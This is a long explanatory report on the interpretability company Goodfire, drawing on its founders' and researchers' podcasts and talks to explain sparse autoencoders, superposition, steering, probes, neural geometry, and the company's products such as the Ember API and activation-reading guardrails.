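# What Goodfire's founders and researchers say in podcasts, interviews and talks

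## The speakers, the interviews and the ideas they assume

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies what happens inside artificial neural networks and sells tools and services based on that work. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath started it in 2024. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts and computations. The field exists because developers mostly cannot explain why their systems work. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, called weights, until its answers are good, and nobody writes the rules it uses to produce them.

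In August 2024, McGrath distinguished mechanistic interpretability from other kinds on Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Mechanistic work studies the internals of the model itself, while other methods relate a model's outputs to its inputs or fit a simpler model that imitates it. Since then, Goodfire's founders and staff have explained and promoted mechanistic work in long interviews, conference talks and lectures.

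### Paths to Goodfire

Balsam, the chief technology officer, came from outside the field. He studied neuroscience, then worked as an early engineer at several startups, the last of them an AI recruiting company called RippleMatch. After ChatGPT appeared, he led the effort to build generative AI into RippleMatch's product, and he found it hard to engineer well with a system he could not inspect. Bias was a particular worry, and the company could not use language models for some hiring tasks because it could not guarantee their behavior. Balsam told Labenz that he soon decided nothing was worth working on except reducing the risks of AI. Ho, who had founded RippleMatch and is now Goodfire's chief executive, reached the same conclusion at about the same time, and the two gave notice within a week of each other.

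McGrath, the chief scientist, moved into machine learning from a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and took up interpretability there. His work included a study of the chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program trained without human games. He left in 2023 without a clear plan and spent time at South Park Commons, a community in San Francisco, thinking about a question the whole field faced, "What's it good for?" He decided the best way to find out was to start a company. He had already written up many of the ideas that Balsam and Ho were discussing, and people in the field introduced the three.

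The founders had somewhat different motives: worry about risk, and a wish to test whether a science was useful. Balsam drew on both in 2024 when he argued for making Goodfire a company rather than a nonprofit. He argued that interpretability at scale needs a lot of computing power, which investors can pay for, and that paying customers are a check on whether the research is useful to them. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission.

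Four colleagues also speak for the company. Myra Deng, head of product, came from the investment firm Two Sigma. Mark Bissell spent about three years at the software company Palantir, much of it on health care projects, and was one of Goodfire's first ten or so employees. Lee Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He had earlier worked on sparse autoencoders at the AI company Conjecture, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. Nick Cammarata helped start the field at OpenAI alongside Chris Olah, who is now at Anthropic. Cammarata was advising Goodfire by 2024 and has since joined it as a researcher.

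### Where they have spoken

The main appearances, in order:

- 17 August 2024. Balsam and McGrath introduced the company in The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), shortly after raising their first $7 million. Most of the episode is a tour of the field, since Goodfire had not yet released anything.
- 29 May 2025. The same two returned for The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), again after a funding round, and discussed how closely their tools match what a model really computes.
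- 3 June 2025. Sharkey talked to Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), about taking apart a network's weights instead of its activations. That August he discussed a successor method in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*.
- Mid-2025. Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, made the practical case to software engineers at the AI Engineer World's Fair.
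- 8 July 2025. Ho set out the company's ambitions and his timetable for them in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* (2025), an episode of the venture firm's podcast Training Data.
- Autumn 2025. Staff gave guest lectures in a Stanford course, AP293, which Goodfire posted in December.
- 6 February 2026. Deng and Bissell described customers and products in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). The occasion was a new funding round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.
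- 5 March 2026. Balsam and McGrath presented intentional design, their plan to use interpretability during training, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.
- Summer 2026. Balsam appeared alone in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, for the launch of the company's research agent, Silico. The show's own page gives no date, but the episode was online by 8 August.
- October 2026. Cammarata gave an interview to MIT Technology Review the day after a 26,000-word essay of his drew wide attention. The news site Newsroom America summarised the exchange, along with replies from critics, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

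### Interests and transcripts

Almost nobody in these conversations is neutral. Labenz told listeners in 2024 that he had made "a very small investment" in Goodfire and called himself an interested party. Sequoia Capital invests in startups, but another firm, Lightspeed, led Goodfire's first round, and it is unclear whether Sequoia holds a stake. The Latent Space hosts opened with congratulations on Goodfire's new valuation.

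The guests have far more at stake than the hosts, because they are selling a product, recruiting researchers and, for much of this period, raising money. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer. It also described the startup as backed by Anthropic, whose research the founders often praise. The praise may well be deserved, but the founders have a financial tie to Anthropic.

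The interviews are still good evidence of what the speakers believed on a given date, including doubts that a company would leave out of a press release. In 2024, McGrath answered several of Labenz's questions with some version of "nobody knows". The hosts also sometimes challenge the speakers. Roelof Botha of Sequoia asked Ho whether people need to understand neural networks at all, given how long they used medicines without knowing the chemistry. But a founder's description of his own company's result is weak evidence of whether a method works, and the published experiment counts for more.

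The transcripts also need careful reading. The Cognitive Revolution warns that software produces its recent transcripts and may get words or speakers wrong. Its May 2025 transcript has "Gunfire" for Goodfire, in a line attributed to Labenz that Balsam probably spoke. Latent Space's transcript has a host suggesting that OpenAI "wouldn't have avoided" a problem with Goodfire's help, when he evidently meant that it would have. The notes to the Silico episode include an entry marked "Unverified reference", for a paper whose identifier did not match its title. Errors like these usually don't obscure a long explanation, but they may change a striking phrase or add or drop a "not".

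### Activations, features and superposition

The speakers assume a handful of technical ideas, and McGrath's explanation from August 2024 is still a good introduction to most of them. His example was Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then passes them through a stack of layers. Between one layer and the next, each token's position has a list of 4,096 numbers called activations. The network computes these as it processes an input, while its weights stay fixed. The largest Llama 3 model has 16,384 activations at each position.

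Balsam compares the list to a computer's working memory. Each layer reads the variables stored there and writes changes that later layers can use. McGrath extends the comparison to a program with many threads, one for each token. A component called attention passes information between threads, and another, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes information within each thread.

The name "Michael Jordan" shows how much those 4,096 numbers have to hold. The model receives it as two tokens. In McGrath's account, which he admitted was partly intuition, the first layers combine the tokens into a single item. The next layers look up facts about Jordan and add them to the numbers. They include facts the sentence may never need, because attention uses only earlier tokens and the rest of the sentence isn't available yet. If the sentence turns out to be about which sport he plays, later layers extract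 "basketball".

Some neurons (the units in a layer, each of which contributes one number to the list) stand for a single thing, but most respond to several. Labenz recalled a network that OpenAI trained around 2017 to predict the next letter in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive, well enough to match the best sentiment classifiers of the time. McGrath described a more typical neuron, in an image model, that might respond both to the wheels of cars and to the ears of cats. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. McGrath found them oddly encouraging, because a neuron that fires on only two to four things suggests a structure that someone could untangle, whereas one that fired on everything would be hopeless.

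The standard response was to look for features instead of single neurons. A feature is a pattern across many activations that represents a concept, and researchers often treat it as a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In his Sequoia Capital interview, Ho described how features combine into circuits. In his example, detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels together make up a detector for cars.

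Superposition is the idea that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap slightly. The arithmetic is simple. Give each concept *i* a direction *d*ᵢ of length one, and let *a*ᵢ be how strongly the concept is present. The activations are then the sum

*x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

We can read off concept *j* by taking the dot product of *x* and *d*ⱼ. The result is *a*ⱼ plus an error from each other active concept *i*, equal to *a*ᵢ times the overlap between *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ. The errors would vanish if all the directions were at right angles, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions, and the world contains many more concepts than that. Many more directions are nearly at right angles, since two random ones in this space typically overlap by only about 1/64. A model can therefore use far more than 4,096 directions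 with a little interference, provided that few concepts are active at once. Ordinary text mostly meets that condition, since a passage about sport is rarely also about chemistry and medieval history.

McGrath thought three pressures shape how a model arranges its concepts. Important concepts tend to get their own neuron, the rest go wherever they fit, and related concepts end up in related places. Labenz wondered whether models sometimes behave strangely because a prompt combines concepts that rarely appear together, and these interfere with each other. McGrath thought this might explain why some gibberish prompts derail models, but said no one had settled the question.

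Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, now disputes part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model containing the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He attributes much of the remaining mess in the model to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and critics doubt that it makes the hard problems any easier. Still, for two years Goodfire's speakers mostly talked as if superposition were the obstacle, and their enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders makes little sense without that assumption.

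### Sparse autoencoders, steering and probes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. McGrath played down the mystery: it is a very wide MLP with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. It takes the 4,096 activations *x*, expands them into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then uses *f* to rebuild an approximation *x̂* of the original. In a common version, training minimises

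‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + |*f*₃| + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. If the activations really are a sum of a few overlapping directions, the best way to keep both terms low is to find those directions and represent each with its own feature. Balsam compared the process to unzipping a compressed file. McGrath, still a little amazed by it in 2024, said the scheme had worked "way better than it was reasonable to expect".

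Using SAEs is also expensive. McGrath gave the example of an SAE with three billion parameters for a single middle layer of Llama 3 8B, and saw good reason to go to 12 billion, which would make it larger than the model itself. Covering every layer's main components would take 96 SAEs. Some performance is also lost in the reconstruction. Running the model on the rebuilt activations recovered about 95 per cent of its performance by the usual measure, and the lost part can represent millions of dollars in training costs.

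The slots come without names, so researchers label them by showing a language model passages in which a feature is active and asking what the passages have in common. Cammarata helped to introduce this technique for neurons. By May 2025 McGrath was calling the standard version "a little primitive". To identify a feature, he would also change its strength and watch what the model being studied did.

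Changing a feature's strength in this way is called steering, and Anthropic provided the best-known example in 2024. Its researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside their model Claude. They released a version called Golden Gate Claude with that feature held at an artificially high level, and the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge. As Labenz worked through it with McGrath, steering multiplies the feature's direction *d* by a chosen strength α and adds the result to the activations whenever the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*, with no retraining. McGrath did not know exactly how Anthropic had done it, but pointed out that a single fixed edit is easy to build into a model. The hard part is serving a model with perhaps 34 million adjustable features and letting each user change different ones. Goodfire hoped to build products on that capability.

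The demonstration was funny, but it also tested whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. A feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up might only be a by-product of something else in the network. If turning it up makes the model talk about the bridge, the feature helps cause that behaviour. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, as McGrath explained in 2025, because the feature may be real but mislabelled.

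A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that reads one chosen property from the activations, such as whether a statement is likely to be false or whether a passage contains someone's private details. Researchers collect examples with and without the property, record the activations *x*, and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* separates the two groups. A probe detects only the property it was trained on, whereas an SAE needs no labels and may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But a probe takes very little compute to run, because the model has already computed *x*. Deng and Bissell also discussed some detection tasks in which classifiers on raw activations were more accurate than those using an SAE's features.

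## How far neural networks can be understood, and how soon

Goodfire's founders want to explain everything a neural network computes, including what probes and SAEs miss. They have stayed confident about that goal but changed their minds about how to reach it. In 2024 they thought SAEs were the breakthrough, but by 2026 they were looking for curved shapes that an SAE tends to break into pieces.

### Why they expected to succeed

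McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2024 that many people used to think of networks as "magical trash", which somehow gave accurate answers with nothing meaningful inside. Evidence against this view built up slowly, such as the finding that in early language models the step from "king" to "queen" pointed the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". SAEs then let researchers work at a larger scale. McGrath compared the older research to Santiago Ramón y Cajal drawing neurons one at a time under a microscope, and the newer research to sequencing in bulk. SAEs also gave researchers metrics to compete on, such as how much of a model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

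Labenz asked McGrath what a sceptic could still say. McGrath replied that the uninterpretable concepts had become a "God of the gaps". Sceptics had first denied that models contained meaningful concepts, then called the ones people found unimportant, and then retreated to subtler objections. He set a high bar for declaring a feature beyond understanding, because humanity had worked out relativity and built rockets. He said that removing such a feature would wreck the model's output, yet nobody could make sense of what triggered it or what it did, however long they tried. He didn't know of a case. But he also said that researchers were starting with the easiest features, so their successes reveal little about the hardest ones, and some of those might never be worth the effort of explaining.

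Balsam argued that a model has to compress its training data. It has a limited number of weights and an enormous amount of text to fit, so training favours structures that the model can reuse. McGrath added that developers usually show a language model each document only once, which makes memorising a poor use of space. A trained network should therefore contain an organised summary of the patterns in its data, and Balsam said it would be more surprising if researchers could get no insight into that summary than if they could get some.

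This is a good reason to expect structure, but a weaker reason to expect structure that people can read. A zip file is also compact, but it looks like noise until someone unzips it. Models also memorise a great deal. Labenz said Claude had recommended to him, by name, a Brazilian river-cruise company with one boat. McGrath said nobody could explain how models store facts after seeing them so few times. Balsam himself told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 that messy heuristics might "make up the bulk of the computation most of the time".

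A later Goodfire experiment partly separated memorisation from general skills. Small changes to the weights behind a memorised passage ruin the model's recall of that passage but barely affect its performance across a large batch of text, while changes to the weights behind general skills harm performance throughout the batch. The team ranked combinations of weights by their effect on the batch and removed those that mattered least. The model got better at some reasoning tasks. On The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, Labenz suggested that a model reduced to pure reasoning would be easier to interpret. McGrath wasn't sure, since it might be a "giant thicket of logical entailments" with no familiar concepts to help people understand it.

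### The 2028 prediction

In the quick-fire round that closed Ho's July 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, the host Sonya Huang asked whether people would ever "confidently understand the features, the circuits, the patterns, the weights" of a neural network, and when. Ho thought they would, though perhaps not in those terms, and said it might take a new idea of what a model's basic units of computation are. He then said "hold me to this" and predicted that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". Just before the predictions, he had joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong they were. The stronger phrase often attributed to him, that we will "fully decode neural nets by 2028", comes from Huang's introduction.

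He didn't define "it all". Earlier in the interview he had offered one measure of progress, the share of a network that researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they extract, and he called the existing map partial. Botha suggested that the task might be endless because models keep growing. Ho answered that the tools scale too. Goodfire had already trained SAEs on R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and the language models that label features do it better as they become more capable.

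Ho was more cautious in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a Goodfire essay from about the same time. He gave no year, called the timeline "uncertain" and wrote that "success is not guaranteed". His main reason for hope was that researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and run any experiment they like, which biologists cannot do with a cell. He also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so it had hardly been tried at scale. But he thought the field needed breakthroughs in the geometry of representations, in attention, in linking representations to computations, and in finding circuits at scale, which together make up most of the problem. The essay is the better guide to his considered view, and it suggests why he sees the work as urgent. Ho thinks interpretability is in a race with AI progress, and some leaders in the field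 expect human-level AI within a few years. So 2028 may partly be the date by which he thinks people will need to understand neural networks.

### Two gaps and a "proto-paradigm"

Six weeks before Ho's interview, his co-founders had told The Cognitive Revolution how much the field still lacked. McGrath called it "proto-paradigmatic", borrowing from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued that scientists work within a shared set of assumptions until too many anomalies pile up. He said people at Anthropic and Goodfire mostly assumed that networks contain things people can understand. They also shared a view of features as directions, packed together by superposition and joined into circuits. He thought too few researchers elsewhere accepted this for it to count as a paradigm. Goodfire has since revised the idea that features are directions, and Cammarata has criticized superposition.

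The field lacked the right algorithm more than it lacked money. McGrath said he would love to spend a million dollars on one interpretability training run and get a million dollars' worth of information, but for now "it wouldn't be a productive way to spend it". This makes a forecast with a date harder to defend, because more money can buy computing power but can't ensure that someone finds a new idea by a given time.

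McGrath divided the problem into two gaps. Engineering has narrowed the first, which is between the model and the SAE's approximation of it. The original sparsity penalty shrinks every feature's strength, which harms the reconstruction. Newer designs avoid this with a cutoff or a fixed number of active features. Other researchers train the SAE inside the model, so that it learns to preserve the model's behavior as well as its activations.

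The second gap is between a feature and its label, which may be wrong even when the feature is real. Balsam said that some features have no obvious counterpart in the text because they track a step in the model's procedure, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Features in DNA models are even harder to label, because a language model can only generate explanations that resemble something in its training data, and biologists have no explanation for much of the genome.

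An SAE can also score better while describing the model worse. Researchers testing whether models represent a word's first letter noticed an SAE feature that meant, roughly, "starts with A, unless the word is aardvark". A separate aardvark feature covered that case, because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. This problem, called feature absorption, led to "Matryoshka" SAEs, in which a first group of features has to reconstruct what it can before later groups fill in the rest.

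McGrath thought minimum description length was the better measure. Michael Pearce, a Goodfire researcher, had co-written a paper on it. By this measure, the best of several equally accurate descriptions of a network is the one that takes the fewest bits to send. Suppose a "dog" feature is active in 1 passage out of 64, and a "poodle" feature in a quarter of those. Reporting an event with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If the description treats the two features as unrelated, reporting that both are active takes 6 + 8 = 14 bits. If it includes the fact that poodles are dogs, this takes 6 + 2 = 8 bits. A plain sparsity count is two active features either way, so it doesn't favor the description that includes the relationship. Unfortunately, McGrath said, nobody could yet train an interpreter directly on description length.

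### Seven features or one ring

The days of the week are the speakers' favourite example of structure that an SAE misses. Several studies have found that language models arrange the days in a circle. If we number them *k* = 0 to 6, their positions in an idealised version are

(cos *θ*, sin *θ*), where *θ* = 2π*k*/7

The angle alone identifies the day. An SAE works with fixed directions, so it finds seven features. A feature pointing at Monday would have strength 1 on Monday and about 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, so a cutoff above 0.62 would leave it active only on Monday. McGrath pointed out that for a quantity that varies smoothly around a ring, an SAE could keep adding features forever, using any amount of computing power to describe a single number.

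The seven labels are correct but leave out how the days relate. On the ring, moving forward *m* days is a rotation by 2π*m*/7 from any starting point. Seven unrelated features would need 49 separate rules, one for each day and each shift from zero to six, which Balsam calls "spaghetti code".

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds and found what looked like a set of overlapping rules of thumb. In 2025 Balsam wondered whether Claude really adds this clumsily, or whether a tool designed to find separate features had split up a smooth calculation. Other researchers, whom Ho cites in Goodfire's essay, found that language models place numbers along a helix and add by rotating. In a simplified version, the helix turns once every ten numbers, so each unit is 36 degrees. To find the last digit of 17 + 54, we add 252 degrees for the 7 and 144 for the 4. The total is 396 degrees, which is one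 full turn plus 36, so the answer ends in 1.

By the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath was criticizing circuits in general. Tracing how a model computes 17 + 54 records one run of an algorithm, and tracing 13 + 99 records another. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and he argued that a real explanation should cover them all at once. For that, he said, researchers need to know the manifold (the whole set of values an input can take) and how each layer transforms its shape.

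The smooth account could also mislead, because models may well use clumsy rules in some places and a researcher looking for curves could overlook them. Balsam said he wanted an "algorithmically neutral" tool that would show whether a model used an elegant method, a half-baked heuristic or a memorised answer.

### The tree of life and the periodic table

Geometry has since become one of Goodfire's main research topics, with its own collection of posts, *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). The opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, lists loops for the days and months, curves for the years of history, and a surface of colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. It calls the evidence for such shapes "abundant and undeniable". On The Cognitive Revolution that summer, Balsam suggested thinking of a model as a "sparse mixture of subspaces", such as a space for weekdays inside a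 larger one for calendar time. He compared knowing the features without their geometry to knowing the periodic table without knowing chemistry.

The most striking case is from 2025, when Goodfire studied Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that learned to predict DNA sequences from many species. Evolution produced those sequences, so Balsam's team guessed that the model would represent how closely species are related. They ran DNA from known species through it, compared the model's activations for each species, and recovered a tree much like biologists' tree of life.

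Labenz wondered aloud whether the periodic table was recoverable from a model trained on raw chemical data, and Balsam answered, "We've actually done this and it is." In that exchange, he didn't name the model, describe the method or say how accurate the result was.

In all of these examples, researchers knew the shape before they looked, which weakens the evidence. A picture of seven points in a circle is weak evidence by itself, because seven points in a space of thousands of dimensions can almost always be projected onto some plane in any arrangement. Interventions are better evidence. When Goodfire moved activations along the curves, the models' outputs changed in a matching way, including in a model that predicts the position of a car rolling on a hill.

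Methods that find shapes without labels would be even more convincing. Goodfire's candidate is the block-sparse featurizer, an SAE that gives each feature a short list of numbers instead of one, so that a single feature could represent "day of the week" as a ring. Balsam's team tests such methods by checking whether they rediscover known structures, such as the ones for numbers. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* calls finding the shapes "only half the battle". Researchers would still have to work out what a model does with them.

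### Dark matter and the doubters

Josh Engels and colleagues have produced some of the most awkward evidence for the optimists. As McGrath explained it to The Cognitive Revolution, they trained SAEs of increasing size and asked whether a large enough one would capture all of a model's activations. A simple way to express the question is to write the unexplained share for an SAE of size *n* as

*U*(*n*) = *c* + *A* *n*^(−*α*)

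Engels and colleagues found that *c* is positive, so the curve flattens and some of the activations remain unexplained at any size. They called this unexplained part "dark matter". If *c* were zero, each tenfold increase in size would remove the same fraction of the remaining error, and researchers could keep improving accuracy by increasing the size.

Labenz pointed out that language models' scaling curves also have a floor. McGrath thought that floor was easier to explain, because text is partly unpredictable and the same opening can lead to different endings, whereas an SAE only has to reproduce its input. He suggested that what SAEs fail to reconstruct might be memorised material or curved structure that they handle badly. It could also be noise with no effect on the model's output, which the study would not have shown because it measured activations rather than performance. As of May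 2025 he knew of no repeat with newer methods, and he expected that one would find dark matter again. Block-sparse featurizers are a natural method to try because they don't assume that each feature is a single direction. When Labenz asked in 2026 whether one could match the original model closely enough to run in production, Balsam thought something similar would probably work for the activations passed between layers, but he gave no figure.

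Balsam noted that an SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything, because a wide enough SAE could give every training example its own feature.

Other doubts are about explanation itself. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who supports the field, collected them for a workshop that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) includes the objection that faithful explanations grow with the system they explain, until they are too long to be useful. Potts replies, much as Ho does, that people built these networks and can inspect them completely, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. Complete access does make the data easier to gather, but it doesn't limit how long the explanation has to be. Researchers could at least make this dispute measurable by using description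 length. Potts concedes that current approaches may not deliver.

### Advice to researchers

The founders most consistently recommend methods that need no labels and improve with more computing power. Balsam doesn't think interpretability can keep up with superintelligent models otherwise. He expects such methods to look worse than hand-built ones for a while and then overtake them, as happened with the training of language models. McGrath is just as keen, but he warns that every architecture has a hypothesis built in, such as the SAE's assumption that features are directions.

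For that reason McGrath also wants people to spend time just looking at models, as a naturalist would. Nobody predicted feature absorption, for example, and it was found because someone followed up an odd result. He recommends old papers too, because statisticians and computer scientists worked on sparse coding long before language models. When the speakers at a 2024 conference tutorial on sparsity said they would not cover interpretability, he was delighted, because he expected to learn things no one else in his field knew.

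McGrath wants AI systems to label features by running the experiments he would run himself, including tracing which earlier features feed into a feature and what it affects later. Silico now automates much of this kind of work.

McGrath also thinks that understanding a network will take both activations and weights, because he pictures it as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose connections are weights, and a simplified version of that graph will need both. Parameter decomposition, the approach Sharkey's group works on, splits the weights into components of which only a few matter for any given input. By 2026 Goodfire had used it to remove a language model's German while keeping its Dutch. Balsam now expects to need several tools, with parameter decomposition for attention and something like a block-sparse featurizer for the activations between layers. Some of his colleagues think parameter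 decomposition may be enough on its own.

### What would settle it

Ho proposed no test for 2028, but his colleagues' standards can be combined into one. A team would produce a description of a capable language model that is far shorter than the model. The description would preserve nearly all of the model's performance, and its error would keep falling as the team put in more effort. It would also cover inputs the team had never examined and predict the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Researchers outside Goodfire would then have to confirm it.

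An example Balsam gave in 2026 shows how incomplete the understanding of these models still is. Language models consistently say yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the error to a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough, and turning it up corrected the answer. The explanation is impressive, but it covers one mistake that other people had already noticed, whereas a full account of the model would have let someone predict the mistake from its internals.

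The founders have described nothing close to that for a whole language model, and two years is a short time to get there, even with AI agents doing more of the research. Ho could also mean something more modest, that by 2028 researchers will agree on what the basic units of a network are but still have most of the explaining to do. That is easier to believe, but it would require the researchers who study geometry and those who decompose weights to agree on one account, which they haven't yet done inside Goodfire.

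## Steering, monitoring and scientific discovery as products

Goodfire began selling interpretability before anyone could explain a whole model. Balsam defended this on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 by comparing an SAE to an early microscope, through which biologists could see only part of a cell but still learned a great deal. Nobody knew which uses customers would pay for, and Goodfire has changed its answer several times. It started with steering, which has turned out to be one of the harder uses to sell.

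### Why they started a company

Computing power was one of the founders' two reasons for choosing a company over a nonprofit. McGrath explained on The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that training SAEs takes a lot of it, mostly to run the language model and collect its activations. Goodfire saved the activations to disk so that it could collect them once and then train ten or a hundred SAEs with different settings. It needed that many attempts because tiny differences at the start could produce quite different SAEs.

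Balsam expected Goodfire to spend "a decent amount" of its first $7 million on computing. The company raised another $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic invested $1 million, and Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that this was Anthropic's first corporate investment. Goodfire raised a further $150 million in February 2026.

The other reason was paying customers. McGrath said some results make a good paper but fail when anyone tries to use them, and he wanted to find out which. He also raised the possibility that some other method might always be better for any given task, which matters more to a business than to a scientist. He thought this unlikely, and explained why with a friend's analogy. Farmers improved wheat for centuries by keeping the plants they liked, and then genetic engineers learned to change it directly. Fine-tuning (further training on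 chosen examples) resembles the old method, and McGrath expected engineering models directly to work better.

### Ember

Steering was the first test of that analogy. McGrath wanted to serve a model "with all the dials attached", instead of one fixed edit like Golden Gate Claude's. For user *u*, the activations *x* would become

*x* + *α*ᵤ₁*d*₁ + *α*ᵤ₂*d*₂ + *α*ᵤ₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a feature's direction and each *α* is that user's setting for it. This is awkward because servers save money by processing many people's requests together, and now each request needs its own sum. The directions also take up memory. At 4,096 numbers each, 34 million of them would need about 139 billion numbers, or 17 times as many as Llama 3 8B itself. A smaller SAE makes this much easier. One that Goodfire later trained for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features, whose directions take up only about 134 million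 numbers.

The first public version was a desktop preview for steering Llama 3 8B, which McGrath (2024) announced that September in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*. Ember followed on 23 December. Goodfire described it as the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, meaning that a developer's program could change the features of a model running on Goodfire's servers. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, developers could search for features in Llama 3.3 70B, edit them, and save the result as a "variant" to reload later. They could also use features to classify text. AutoSteer chose which features to edit, and how strongly, to produce a requested behaviour. Early users included Apollo Research and the Japanese internet company Rakuten.

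Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a test of how well steering worked. The team asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 for being both coherent and pirate-like. A little pirate speech appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed fully at about 0.5. At 0.6, most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the model had converted some into knots and other nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave the answer a high score because the team hadn't asked it to check the facts.

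Ember is no longer available. In February 2026, about 14 months after launch, Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated the demo and the API. The company had already released the SAEs behind Ember in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, so researchers with their own hardware could steer those models without it.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The notice gave no reason, but on Latent Space the same month, Deng said Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and found that it "fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". The pirate test compared different strengths of steering, but it didn't compare steering with the obvious alternative of asking the model to talk like a pirate. Prompting is easy to try, needs no SAE, and works on models whose weights are private.

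By then Goodfire could steer much larger models. Bissell showed the hosts a coding agent running on Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and asked it to find a bug in a large codebase. While it worked, he turned up feature 43205, and the model's reasoning and answers drifted into Gen Z slang, though it could still call its tools. Running the model took eight high-end GPUs, and Goodfire had collected three billion activations in one night to study a version of it. One of the hosts said it was unclear what anyone would use live steering for in production. Bissell mentioned one practical use, a feature that made answers more concise. Deng said the company did not want steering to be useful only for style, and that making a model reason well about law would take breakthroughs in learning algorithms.

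Bissell also described work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, including a Goodfire researcher, suggesting that steering and prompting do much the same thing. They used steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt would need before the model copied them. Deng called the two methods formally equivalent "in the limit". If a long enough prompt can do what steering does, customers have reason to pay for steering only if it is more precise, cheaper or more convenient.

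By the summer Balsam had a better explanation for Ember's failures. He told The Cognitive Revolution that users of the demo kept finding a "sweet spot" between too little steering, which had no effect, and too much, which produced gibberish. He now attributes this to steering in straight lines. On the ring of days of the week, the straight path from Monday to Friday cuts across the middle, where there is no day. If the ring has radius 1, the path's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. Following the ring backwards through Sunday and Saturday keeps the activations in places the model has learned to use.

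Goodfire has applied curved steering to harder cases. Balsam said that language models represent emotions on a wheel, arranged by pleasantness and intensity, and that following the wheel consistently changes the emotional tone of an answer, whereas turning up "sad" often failed. He said the team had also struggled for a long time to steer protein models, but with the new methods it could control the number of blades in a beta propeller, a roughly fan-shaped protein structure. He gave no success rates and compared curved steering only with straight steering, so prompting and fine-tuning may still be better for ordinary language tasks. The protein result is more promising commercially, because most protein models can't follow instructions written in ordinary language.

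Even so, Balsam called steering "cheating". Steering proves that a mechanism matters, but the trained model still has the fault and someone has to keep correcting it.

### Guardrails that read activations

Steering was no longer central to Goodfire by May 2025, when Balsam named the three uses the company cared about most: scientific discovery, guardrails and creative tools. He imagined musicians asking for a little more saxophone in a generated solo without changing anything else. Goodfire released a demo that let people edit images through a model's features, and Bissell said in February 2026 that it was still online. When Balsam listed the company's markets on The Cognitive Revolution that March, he named life sciences, enterprise, financial services and government, but not creative tools.

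Guardrails did better. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam argued for them using the example of a company that adds rules to its prompt whenever its chatbot does something wrong. After enough rules, the chatbot gets worse at its job. The company then pays for a second large model to check the output, but this judge also performs poorly with a long list of rules, and splitting the list means paying for more calls. A small fine-tuned checker is cheaper to run, but many companies lack the data or expertise to train one. Goodfire offered instead to read the activations of the model already running.

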